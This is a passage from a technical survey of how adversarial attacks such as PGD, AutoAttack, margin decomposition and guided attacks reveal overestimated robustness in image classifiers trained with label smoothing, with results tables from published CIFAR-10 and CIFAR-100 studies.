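The left column covers the network that Croce and Hein had rescaled. On this network, both floating-point losses and the plain margin loss come within 0.4 points of AutoAttack with a small fraction of the computation. GAMA fails completely, probably because it computes its margin from softmax probabilities. The theory added little in practice, as T-MIFPE improved on MIFPE by at most 0.2 points on any CIFAR network and was slightly weaker on two ImageNet networks.

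Yu and colleagues attribute the gains over cross-entropy on all their networks to smaller floating-point errors. This explanation fits the network with oversized logits but probably not TRADES, because a logit gap of 5 gives a wrong class a probability of roughly 0.007, about 100,000 times the rounding error. Rescaling the logits also changes how much weight each wrong class gets in the gradient, which is a likelier reason for a gain of two points.

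### Small logits and wrong classes that are nearly equal

Heavy label smoothing and strong logit penalties cause the opposite problem, in which the logits fall in a narrow band and the wrong classes are nearly level. The cross-entropy gradient weights each logit gap by the probability of its wrong class, so the attack works almost entirely on one gap if one wrong class is well ahead of the others. If nine wrong classes are level, the attack shrinks the average of the nine gaps, although it needs to close only one.

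A small example shows how this can send the attack the wrong way. Suppose the attacker can move an image along one direction by an amount u between −1 and 1. Wrong class A has a gap of 0.8 − u, and wrong classes B and C each have a gap of 1 + 0.7u. At u = 1, the gap to A is −0.2, so the prediction is wrong. At the starting point, u = 0, the three gaps get weights proportional to exp(−0.8) ≈ 0.45 for A and exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 each for B and C. Increasing u lowers the loss there, because the loss changes at a rate proportional to 0.45 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.37 ≈ −0.07. PGD therefore moves to u = −1, where the gaps are 1.8, 0.3 and 0.3 and the prediction is still correct.

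The cross-entropy loss is 0.97 at u = −1 and 0.95 at u = 1, so even an attack that found the highest loss in the interval would end at a correctly classified image. Multiplying the logits by 10 solves the problem. The weights become exp(−8) and exp(−10), so A counts more than seven times as much as B or C, and PGD moves towards u = 1.

An attack of this kind exposed a prominent defence in 2021. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), known as GAIRAT, starts from the idea that a network has too little capacity to fit all adversarial examples equally well. It counts the number κ of PGD steps, out of K, for which a training image keeps its correct prediction, and weights the image's loss by

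$$w = \tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big).$$

With λ = 0 and ten steps, an image that the network misclassifies from the start has a weight of nearly 1, an image with κ = 5 has a weight of 0.5, and an image that withstands all ten steps has a weight of about 0.00005. Training thus concentrates on images near the decision boundary.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) ran PGD with the logits multiplied by a constant before the softmax, which they varied from 0.01 to 100. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Friendly adversarial training uses adversarial examples that only just cause an error.

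| Training | PGD-20 | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD-40, five restarts | PGD-40, five restarts, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

With its logits multiplied, GAIRAT lost ten points of accuracy under PGD-20 and ended up below plain adversarial training. Taking 200 very small steps on the original logits had barely lowered its accuracy, so the usual convergence check would not have revealed the problem. On the other two networks, multiplying the logits weakened the attack, because a gap of 7 becomes 70 and the rounding error described by Yu and Xu then removes the correct logit from the gradient.

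Hitaj and colleagues thought that the larger logits restored a gradient that training had suppressed, and cited Croce and Hein's rescaling experiment in support. But that experiment made the logits smaller, and enlarging logits cannot fix underflow. The near-equal weights of the wrong classes are a better explanation, and later measurements are consistent with it. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) measured the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one on adversarial training images. On a ResNet-18, the gap averaged 3.66 with plain adversarial training, 0.26 with GAIRAT and 0.03 with MAIL, a related method that weights images by the difference between their softmax probabilities. They repeated the scaling attack with factors from 0.1 to 100, and the accuracy of GAIRAT and MAIL tended to fall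 as the factor grew.

The same paper shows that a margin loss fixes only some of these evaluations. The table gives percentage accuracy for the ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | PGD-100, cross-entropy | PGD-100, margin loss | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.5 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| GAIRAT | 62.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 | 37.7 |
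| MAIL | 55.0 | 42.1 | 49.1 | 39.6 |
| MMA | 51.6 | 51.0 | 56.3 | 37.2 |

For GAIRAT and MAIL, the margin loss brings robust accuracy within 2.5 points of the AutoAttack result. SPSA also beats cross-entropy PGD on both, a sign of gradient masking. For MMA, the margin loss lowers robust accuracy by less than a point compared with cross-entropy, leaving it almost 14 points above the AutoAttack result. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern on their MMA network, where robust accuracy was between 47% and 49% under all six single losses.

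The margin loss can fail because it targets whichever wrong class currently has the smallest gap. Suppose that in the example above A has the gap 1 − 1.2u, and B and C each have the gap 0.8 + 0.6u. At u = 0, B and C have the smallest gap, so the margin loss moves the image to u = −1. Their gaps are still 0.2 there, and the attack is stuck at a local maximum of the margin loss. Multiplying the logits doesn't help, since it only makes cross-entropy behave more like the margin loss. An attack aimed at A moves the image to u = 1, where A's gap is −0.2, so the attack succeeds.

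Targeting each wrong class in turn therefore removes the dependence on which class leads at the start. Different starting points can also help, because A is the closest class wherever u exceeds about 0.11. Uniform noise over 3,072 pixel values usually changes the logits little, so diversified starts first push the network's outputs in random directions. Large steps have a similar effect because they move the image across the allowed region, where another class may lead, before the search settles.

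Croce and Hein's comparison supports using targets. With the DLR loss and five restarts, untargeted APGD left an MMA network with 50.26% accuracy, and targeting nine wrong classes left it with 41.74%. The targeted version was stronger for 35 of the 36 networks they tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Varied starts finally reduced the accuracy of Fu and colleagues' heavily smoothed network to 0.15%.

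### Imbalanced gradients

The margin loss has two terms, the highest wrong logit and the negative of the correct one. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) argued in *Imbalanced Gradients* that an attack following the combined gradient can be misled if one term is much steeper than the other. In their example, the attacker can move an input at x = 0 by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the correct logit steeply, so the combined gradient points right. But the wrong logit also falls on that side, and the prediction stays correct up to x = 2. Moving left would have raised the wrong logit enough to change the prediction.

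To measure the imbalance in a real network, they took the pixels where the gradients of the two terms point in opposite directions and grouped them by which gradient is larger. They then summed the size of the combined gradient over each group and divided the larger sum by the smaller. Several published defences had far higher ratios than a network with plain adversarial training. On those defences, PGD that only raised the highest wrong logit found more adversarial examples than PGD with the full margin loss. On the plain network it found fewer, as expected of an attack that uses only one of the two terms.

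Their margin decomposition attack uses this finding. Each run has 100 steps:

1. For the first 20 steps, the attack either raises the highest wrong logit or lowers the correct one, alternating between the two from one restart to the next.
2. For the other 80 steps, it uses the complete margin loss.

In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and shrinks towards zero. Running the stages in reverse order made the attack weaker than running only the original first stage.

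They ran it on 17 CIFAR-10 defences, all based on adversarial training. On six of them, it brought accuracy more than two points lower than the best of four other untargeted attacks did. The table shows percentage accuracy at ε = 8/255 for these six and for plain adversarial training.

| Training | PGD | Diversified starts | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 45.32 | 47.23 | 44.70 | 44.45 |
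| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05 | 50.85 | 45.07 | 36.46 |
| Feature scattering | 69.35 | 44.89 | 42.16 | 36.65 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20 | 44.73 | 39.39 | 36.61 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61 | 46.32 | 39.91 | 34.19 |
| MMA | 47.96 | 46.43 | 43.82 | 41.51 |
| JARN with one-step adversarial training | 19.36 | 19.73 | 17.32 | 16.55 |

Adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and bilateral adversarial training, which lost between 21 and 28 points, all train on smoothed labels. Ma and colleagues tested whether smoothing was the cause by training a large CIFAR-10 network with and without it, using a smoothing parameter of 0.5. Without adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but accuracy under the margin decomposition attack was 0% with or without smoothing. With adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from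 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under margin decomposition barely changed, from 44.70% to 44.54%. The gains under PGD therefore did not reflect real robustness at this smoothing strength.

Their explanation is that smoothing makes the wrong logits uniform, which shrinks their gradients, so the correct logit's gradient dominates. Adversarial training limits this effect because its training images are perturbed towards particular wrong classes, which keeps the wrong logits from becoming completely uniform.

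Athalye and colleagues had recommended five checks for masked gradients, but these did not reveal the problem when Ma and colleagues applied them to adversarial interpolation, feature scattering, bilateral and sensible adversarial training. On each defense, PGD was stronger than the one-step attack, an attack with no practical bound always succeeded, transferred examples and SPSA did worse than PGD, and 100,000 random points around each image included no adversarial example that PGD had missed. Adding steps and restarts also helped little. On 1,000 images, 400 steps with 100 restarts lowered the accuracy of feature scattering only from 68.64% to 64.10%, while margin decomposition lowered it to 42.16%.

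Imbalance and near-equal wrong classes may not be separate faults, since the same training recipes cause both and the experiments do not isolate them. Targeted attacks recover most of the strength lost to either. The targeted version of Ma and colleagues' attack came within 0.06 points of targeted APGD with the DLR loss on 13 of the 17 defences, and was 0.3 to 1.5 points stronger on the other four. Their finding also applies to gradient-free attacks, since the two-stage loss raised SPSA's success rate against feature scattering from 28.2% to 45.6%.

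### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

Step size, like the choice of loss, can spoil a PGD evaluation. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levels off after a few steps, whatever the fixed step size. More iterations then add little, so the number of steps is a poor measure of the attack's strength. Croce and Hein's replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), needs only a total number of steps and sets everything else automatically.

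APGD begins with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the allowed region, and adds some momentum, so that each move keeps a quarter of the previous one. At fixed checkpoints, it decides whether to halve the step. It does so in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

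After halving the step size, the search returns to the best point so far. For a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores for a long time with large steps and then refines its result. APGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, on which a fixed step of 2ε works as a kind of informed random search.

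AutoAttack combines APGD with two older attacks. An image counts as robust only if all four parts fail on it:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, without a target and without restarts.
- APGD with a targeted DLR loss, run against the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
- FAB, the search for the smallest successful perturbation, run against the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, the only part without gradients, with 5,000 queries.

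The targeted DLR loss for a class t is

$$\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\,(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}.$$

The denominator has to change because the original one would make the loss equal −1 whenever the target class t had the third-highest logit and the prediction was still correct.

Croce and Hein ran the suite with identical settings on 49 deterministic networks from published defences. It measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported on all but one, where its figure was 0.03 points higher. The drop exceeded 10 points on 13 networks and 30 points on 8. Each attack in the suite was much weaker than the best one on at least one network. The gap reached 89 points for cross-entropy APGD, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and 12 for targeted DLR. On one network, cross-entropy APGD left 89.48% accuracy and the targeted DLR attack left none. On another, whose activation function makes its output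 jump abruptly, FAB found no adversarial examples and Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

AutoAttack is still the usual strong test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool behind RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers. Relying on PGD alone is still misleading. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained with a one-step attack kept 51.31% accuracy under PGD-50 but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

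### Where AutoAttack overestimates

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test and did not consider it the strongest possible attack. Ma and colleagues made a stronger ensemble by replacing Square Attack and the targeted DLR attack with two versions of margin decomposition. Their ensemble lowered accuracy by 0.40 points more than AutoAttack on feature scattering, 0.35 on sensible adversarial training and 0.17 on MMA. On most other networks the two ensembles agreed to within 0.05 points, and AutoAttack was slightly stronger on two. AutoAttack therefore slightly overestimates the robustness of networks with imbalanced gradients.

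They can be much larger when only one part of the suite works. On the network with abrupt jumps, AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy, and Square Attack's single run of 5,000 queries accounted for nearly all of the reduction. Croce and Hein then gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts on 500 images, and accuracy fell to 8.0%. Including Square Attack makes inflated results less likely, but a search with a fixed budget can stop too early. This weakens arguments such as the one in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), that masked gradients are unlikely to inflate AutoAttack results because Square Attack needs no gradients.

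Shortened versions of the suite add a smaller error. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, which gives accuracies about 0.5 points higher than on the RobustBench leaderboard. This difference is harmless when networks are compared under identical settings, but it can be as large as the gain some methods claim over a published figure.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents an attack called BETA, which directly maximises the logit gap for each wrong class and keeps the best result. With a standard optimiser and no restarts, BETA estimated the same robustness as AutoAttack's varied suite, which again suggests that an attack's strength depends largely on the choice of target.

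No fixed suite can anticipate every defence, and Croce and Hein had to alter theirs to test randomised defences. They averaged the gradient over 20 computations at each step, evaluated each Square Attack change by its average effect over 20 passes, and left out FAB, whose results lie so close to the decision boundary that random variation makes them fail. In seven of nine cases, the altered suite reduced accuracy to more than 10 points below the published figure.

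In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the original evaluations had tried to use adaptive attacks. Some of their techniques worked on several defences, but none would have been enough for all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each one has to be tailored to a specific defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) presents AutoAttack as a response to the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues. AutoAttack covers the checklist's items on varied attacks and convergence, but a fixed suite can't supply the adaptive attacks that are also on the checklist.

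For networks with softened labels or altered logits, an adaptive attack can often be simple, because the symptoms suggest what to change.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD is close to accuracy on unaltered images, and most gradient entries are zero | The logits are so large that probabilities round to 0 and 1 | Divide the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, or use the DLR loss or MIFPE |
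| PGD succeeds more often when the attacker multiplies the logits, or with a margin loss | The logits are small and the wrong classes nearly equal, so cross-entropy averages over their gaps | Try several multipliers, then attack one wrong class at a time |
| Cross-entropy and margin loss give similar accuracy, but a targeted attack gives much less | The attack follows the class that leads at the start and stops at a local maximum | Target every wrong class, with diversified starts and a first step of 2ε |
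| Raising only the highest wrong logit works better than the full margin loss | The correct logit's gradient dominates | Run margin decomposition, with and without targets |
| Accuracy depends strongly on the step size | A fixed step is too large or too small | Run APGD with increasing numbers of steps |
| Square Attack or SPSA finds examples that gradient attacks miss | The gradient is missing or misleading | Raise the query limit and add restarts until accuracy stops falling |

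## 2019–2022: Heavy label smoothing with weak training attacks

Multi-step adversarial training takes a lot of compute, so researchers tried using a single attack step. Between 2018 and 2020, several defences combined a one-step inner attack with labels that gave the correct class only about half of the probability. Their reported robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 60% to 80%, far above that of plain adversarial training. Croce and Hein later tested two of these defences with AutoAttack, and both had lower robust accuracy than plain adversarial training.

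### Bilateral adversarial training

Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, found that the squared length of the input gradient averaged 395 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 3.8 in an adversarially trained one. They hypothesised that small gradients make a network robust, because gradient attacks are likely to fail when the gradient is extremely small. But PGD follows only the sign of the gradient, so small gradients alone do not stop it.

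To keep the gradients small, they perturbed both the image and the label. The label gives the correct class 1 − δ and divides δ among the K − 1 wrong classes:

$$q_k = \frac{\delta}{K-1}\cdot\frac{v_k - v_{\min} + \gamma}{\bar v - v_{\min} + \gamma},\qquad v_k = -\log p_k .$$

Here v_k is the derivative of the loss with respect to the label, v_min and v̄ are the smallest and average v_k over the wrong classes, and γ is 0.01. The rule therefore moves probability to the classes that raise the loss most, which are the least likely ones. Wang and Zhang set δ separately for each image, to the largest value that keeps the correct class's label at least nine times as large as any other.

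Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, one wrong class 0.2 and the other eight 0.025 each. The rule then sets the label to 0.53 for the correct class, 0.0003 for the most likely wrong class and 0.059 for each of the others. If all the wrong classes are equally likely, the fraction equals 1 and the rule becomes ordinary label smoothing with δ = 0.5, or α ≈ 0.56. Training also pushes the network towards making the wrong classes equally likely, as it does under Goibert and Dohmatob's adversarial label smoothing.

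The inner attack takes one step from a random start towards the most likely wrong class. Wang and Zhang chose this design to prevent label leaking, in which the network learns to read the correct class from the perturbation. A network they trained on plain FGSM, without a random start, correctly classified 55.2% of unaltered images, 99.1% of FGSM examples and none of the PGD-7 examples. With the random start and the targeted step, accuracy under PGD-7 was about 47%.

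Softening the labels accounted for much of the reported gain. Under PGD-20 at ε = 8/255, accuracy was 43.4% with one-hot labels, 53.3% with uniform smoothing at δ = 0.5 and 55.3% with the gradient rule. The best network was trained for longer, on perturbations of 4/255. Its accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 66.9% under PGD-20 and 63.7% under PGD-100. With training perturbations of 8/255 and an otherwise identical training setup, accuracy was 57.5% and 55.2%.

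Oddly, training on smaller perturbations had seemed to protect better against larger ones, but stronger attacks reversed the order. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on two released bilateral networks, accuracy fell from the reported 58.6% and 66.9% to 29.35% and 26.93%. Another released network, whose name suggests training at the full 8/255, kept 36.61% when Ma and colleagues ran AutoAttack on it. All three did worse than the plain adversarially trained network that Croce and Hein tested, which kept 44.04%.

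### Feature scattering

A year later, the same two researchers removed the label from the inner attack altogether. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, argued that attacks guided by the label push all images towards the current decision boundary and encourage label leaking. Their attack instead pushes the network's outputs for a whole batch of images away from the outputs for the unaltered batch. One training step works as follows:

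1. Move every image in the batch to a random point within ε.
2. Compute the cosine distance c_ij between the outputs for each unaltered image i and each perturbed image j.
3. Find the cheapest way to match the two batches. This gives the optimal transport distance, the minimum of Σ T_ij c_ij, where T_ij is the share of image i matched to image j.
4. Take one signed gradient step of size ε that increases this distance.
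5. Update the weights on the perturbed images, with smoothed labels that give the correct class 0.5 (α ≈ 0.56).

The attack rewards any change in the outputs, whether or not it brings the image closer to being misclassified. The training examples are therefore probably not the hardest ones to classify correctly.

On CIFAR-10, feature scattering had 90.0% accuracy on unaltered images, 70.5% under PGD-20 and 60.6% under PGD-100 with the CW loss. Plain adversarial training had 44.9% and 45.4% under the same two attacks. Zhang and Wang credited the feature-scattering perturbations, because accuracy under PGD-20 fell to 56.0% with label-guided perturbations and to 29.9% with random noise. But they trained all three networks with the same label smoothing, so the comparison does not show how much the smoothing contributed. Croce and Hein measured 36.64% accuracy for the released network under AutoAttack.

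### Adversarial vertex mixup

Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, wanted to reduce overfitting. In their experiments, the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network on held-out images stopped improving about halfway through training. Using a simple model with normally distributed features, they argued that, when data are scarce, adversarial training removes features that would still help on new images. They used soft labels to try to prevent this.

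Their method, AVmixup, extends the adversarial perturbation d of an image x by a factor γ to a point called the adversarial vertex, x + γd. It then draws a number r between 0 and 1 at random and trains on

$$\hat x = r\,x + (1-r)(x+\gamma d),\qquad \hat q = r\,\phi(y,\lambda_1) + (1-r)\,\phi(y,\lambda_2),$$

where φ(y, λ) gives the correct class probability λ and divides the rest equally. The main version uses γ = 2, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1. On ten classes, a label with λ = 0.1 is uniform, so the label runs from one-hot at the original image to no information at the vertex. The smoothing factor α at any point is 1 − r, and it averages 0.5.

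Unlike the rest of the family, this version uses ten PGD steps in its inner attack. It kept 58.23% accuracy under PGD-20 and 53.63% with the CW loss, compared with 46.34% and 47.35% for plain adversarial training. Lee and colleagues noticed the smaller gain under the CW loss and conceded that the method might not withstand attacks other than the one used in training.

They reached much higher accuracy by replacing the ten steps with feature scattering, which takes one. With γ = 1, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.7, accuracy was 82.31% under PGD-20 and 69.50% under PGD-100 with the CW loss. The CIFAR-10 results depended strongly on the two label values.

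| Correct class's label at the original image (λ₁) | Label at the vertex (λ₂) | Unaltered images | PGD-20 | PGD-20, CW loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 93.07 | 53.42 | 56.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 92.82 | 57.67 | 55.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 92.25 | 71.55 | 63.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 91.94 | 74.43 | 62.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 92.11 | 78.70 | 62.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 92.37 | 82.31 | 71.88 |

The two settings with a softer label at the vertex have the lowest accuracy under PGD-20, and the three with a firmer label there have the highest. A firmer label at the vertex trains the network to become more confident in the right answer as the image moves along the training perturbation. The cross-entropy loss should then fall in that direction, which would steer PGD away from it. This is an inference from the table, but it fits the CIFAR-100 result, also obtained with the firmer label at the vertex, where accuracy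 was slightly higher on FGSM examples (78.92%) than on unaltered images (78.62%).

Croce and Hein did not include AVmixup in their evaluation. The closest substitute is a 2022 test with a guided attack, which left 46.4%.

### Mask-AT: a controlled test

In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) suspected that label smoothing was the common cause of these inflated results. They built a deliberately simple defence, Mask-AT, from the suspected components. It adds uniform noise of up to ηε to each pixel, takes one FGSM step, clips the result to within ε of the original image, and trains on it with smoothed labels that give the correct class a probability of 1 − δ.

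They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ε = 8/255 and attacked them with PGD-20, using steps of 2/255. Three comparisons matter:

- With one-hot labels (δ = 0), a larger random start raised accuracy on unaltered images and lowered accuracy under PGD-20. PGD found the weakness, so there was no sign of masking.
- With the random start fixed at η = 6, raising δ from 0 to 0.75 raised accuracy under PGD-20 from about 0% to about 75%, and accuracy on unaltered images stayed high. On ten classes, δ = 0.75 equals α ≈ 0.83.
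- With ten attack steps in training instead of one, the effect of smoothing shrank sharply.

The inner attack is so weak because the random start is so large. At η = 6, the noise can move a pixel by up to 48/255. If the FGSM step has its usual length of ε, any pixel that the noise has moved by more than 2ε ends at the same edge of the allowed range whichever way the step goes. The gradient therefore has no influence on two thirds of the pixels, and the training perturbations are close to random noise. A ten-step attack can recover from the random start because it has nine more steps to follow the gradient after the first clipping.

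Only δ changed in the second comparison, so smoothing caused the rise under PGD-20. Mask-AT also shows that a one-step attack with heavy smoothing is enough to produce PGD results similar to those of feature scattering, without optimal transport or interpolated images, though those additions may still contribute to feature scattering's results.

### The proposition about weaker gradients

Naseer and colleagues explain the result with a proposition that smoothing weakens the gradients that update the network whenever δ is above 0, and that the network therefore learns a loss surface that is smooth only near the training images. According to them, this suppresses the gradients that attackers need.

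The first claim is false for confident predictions. The derivative of the training loss with respect to the correct logit is p_y − 1 with a one-hot label and p_y − (1 − δ) with a smoothed one. The smoothed derivative is smaller in size only when p_y is below 1 − δ/2. At p_y = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, smoothing increases the derivative's size from 0.01 to 0.09. With the δ of 0.75 used in Mask-AT, the claim is false whenever p_y exceeds 0.625.

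The proposition also concerns the wrong gradient, because an attacker uses the one-hot label whatever label the defender trained on. A network that fits the Mask-AT label exactly gives the correct class probability 0.25 and each wrong class 0.083, so the gradient of the attacker's cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is −0.75 for the correct class and +0.083 for each wrong class. These values are much smaller on an ordinary network that gives the correct class probability 0.99, at −0.01 and about +0.001. A more likely problem is that the nine wrong classes have equal weight, which can misdirect the cross-entropy attack. The experiment is still valid without the proposition because its result is based on measured accuracies.

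### The guided attack

Naseer and colleagues then designed an attack that borrows directions from a second network, the surrogate, whose gradients are not masked. Simply transferring adversarial examples from the surrogate works less well, because they are partly fitted to the surrogate's own weights. Their Guided Projected Gradient Attack (G-PGA) computes gradients through both networks at every step. With z for the logits of the attacked network and s for those of the surrogate, it maximises ℓ₁ − ℓ₂, where

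$$\ell_1 = \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{z(x')\circ s(x')}{\|z(x')\|_2},\,y\right),\qquad \ell_2 = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(z(x'),\,s(x'))}}{e^{\cos(z(x),\,z(x'))}+e^{\cos(z(x'),\,s(x'))}} .$$

Here ∘ is class-by-class multiplication of the two lists of logits, and cos is cosine similarity. In the first loss, dividing by the norm removes the scale of the attacked network's logits. Multiplying by the surrogate's logits brings in the differences between its scores for the wrong classes, which probably helps to break the tie between those classes. Lowering the second loss moves the attacked network's outputs away from those for the original image and towards those of the surrogate.

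The attack needs no restarts. In most experiments, the surrogate was a network trained with TRADES at a low penalty strength, which worked better than an ordinary network or a more strongly regularised one. The table shows percentage accuracy for WideResNets at ε = 8/255, all trained with heavily smoothed labels. The last column gives accuracy under G-PGA with 50 steps.

| Training | Dataset | Unaltered images | PGD-100 | PGD-100, CW loss | G-PGA |
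|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | CIFAR-10 | 90.0 | 68.6 | 60.6 | 40.9 |
| AVmixup | CIFAR-10 | 93.2 | 70.4 | 59.7 | 46.4 |
| Mask-AT | CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 72.9 | 64.6 | 29.7 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 86.2 | 46.8 | 45.8 | 44.7 |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 86.0 | 53.1 | 52.0 | 51.9 |
| Feature scattering | CIFAR-100 | 74.7 | 42.0 | 24.6 | 1.1 |
| AVmixup | CIFAR-100 | 74.5 | 43.2 | 27.4 | 1.9 |
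| Mask-AT | CIFAR-100 | 74.2 | 39.5 | 25.2 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | 60.2 | 25.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |

On CIFAR-100, the three defences had almost no robust accuracy left, while multi-step adversarial training with equally heavy smoothing (δ = 0.5) lost about two points between PGD-100 and G-PGA. Heavy smoothing did not clearly help the multi-step methods. On CIFAR-10, it changed robust accuracy under G-PGA from 44.0% to 44.7% for adversarial training and from 52.8% to 51.9% for TRADES.

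The CIFAR-10 figures for the three defences are probably still too high. Mask-AT's accuracy fell from 41.2% at 10 attack steps to 34.7% at 20 and 29.7% at 50, so the attack had not converged. The AVmixup figure is also uncertain because Naseer and colleagues trained this network themselves, and its 72.1% accuracy under PGD-20 lies between the 58.23% and 82.31% that Lee and colleagues had published for their two versions.

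Naseer and colleagues describe G-PGA as equal to AutoAttack but much faster, taking 87 minutes on CIFAR-10 rather than 682. On feature scattering, the 40.9% accuracy in the table is about four points above AutoAttack's 36.64%, though a ResNet-18 surrogate lowered it to 36.0%. Guidance also improved AutoAttack's components. On the CIFAR-100 feature scattering network, Square Attack left 24.7% accuracy after 5,000 queries, but ten guided steps followed by 1,000 queries left 1.0%.

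### Why the usual checks missed the problem

All three defence papers tested for masked gradients with transferred adversarial examples. Wang and Zhang, for example, found that their network kept 88.8% accuracy on examples from an undefended network and 71.0% on examples from a second bilateral network, but 54.6% under a direct PGD-20 attack. They took this as evidence that their network did not mask gradients. Feature scattering and bilateral training also passed all five standard checks when Ma and colleagues ran them, but networks with imbalanced gradients can pass these checks too.

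These checks look for missing or useless gradients. The gradients of these networks are usable, but they lead PGD to the wrong part of the allowed region. PGD makes progress at each step and therefore beats FGSM, with a success rate of 39.05% against 28.90% on the bilateral network. An unbounded attack still succeeds because it can replace the whole image. SPSA estimates the same gradient, so it has the same problem. Transferred examples are weak against any network trained on perturbed images, even roughly perturbed ones, and random sampling rarely finds adversarial examples. PGD can therefore miss many adversarial examples and still be the strongest attack in the comparison.

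The difference between the cross-entropy and CW losses in the original papers was a warning sign. PGD-20 was about one point weaker with the CW loss than with cross-entropy on the plain adversarially trained baselines in all three papers, but it was stronger with the CW loss on the new defences, by 2.7 points for the best bilateral network, 8.1 for feature scattering and 10.4 for AVmixup combined with feature scattering. On CIFAR-100, switching from cross-entropy to the CW loss lowered the accuracy of feature scattering from 47.2% to 34.6%.

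Feature scattering also lost accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, when attacks simply ran for more steps. Zhang and Wang reported 62.9% accuracy under PGD-20 and 52.0% under PGD-100, while plain adversarial training lost only 1.9 points between the two attacks. When Naseer and colleagues repeated the test, accuracy was 60.6% after 10 steps, 46.1% after 20 and 25.7% after 100.

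## Since 2020: Mild label smoothing in full adversarial training

Mild label smoothing, with a factor of about 0.1 to 0.3, typically adds a few tenths of a percentage point to robust accuracy under AutoAttack when used in adversarial training with a strong inner attack. The best published gain is 0.8 points. Gains this small could also come from chance or from some other training setting. Label smoothing failed when researchers used it in place of adversarial training, and also when they combined heavy smoothing with a one-step training attack.

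### Smoothing factors from 0 to 0.4

By 2020, benchmarks had shown that plain adversarial training with early stopping matched almost all the published improvements on it. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) suspected that ordinary training settings, which differed between papers and were rarely discussed, had distorted the comparisons. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, they varied these settings, including label smoothing, on CIFAR-10, usually one at a time.

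Their baseline was plain adversarial training for 110 epochs with a ten-step inner attack at ε = 8/255. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10. They attacked it with PGD-10 (five restarts), AutoAttack and RayS, a black-box attack that sees only the predicted class. The table shows percentage accuracy for a ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-34-10.

| Smoothing factor | ResNet-18, PGD-10 | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | ResNet-18, RayS | WideResNet, PGD-10 | WideResNet, AutoAttack | WideResNet, RayS |
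|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.58 | 48.51 | 53.34 | 56.60 | 52.19 | 60.07 |
| 0.1 | 54.04 | 48.76 | 53.71 | 56.88 | 52.74 | 59.99 |
| 0.2 | 54.22 | 49.20 | 53.66 | 57.31 | 53.00 | 60.28 |
| 0.3 | 54.34 | 49.24 | 53.59 | 57.55 | 52.70 | 61.00 |
| 0.4 | 54.13 | 48.83 | 53.40 | 57.63 | 52.71 | 60.64 |

Pang and colleagues give no formula for the smoothing factor. If they meant the total probability δ assigned to the wrong classes, their 0.2 equals α ≈ 0.22, a difference too small to matter here. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of the baseline throughout.

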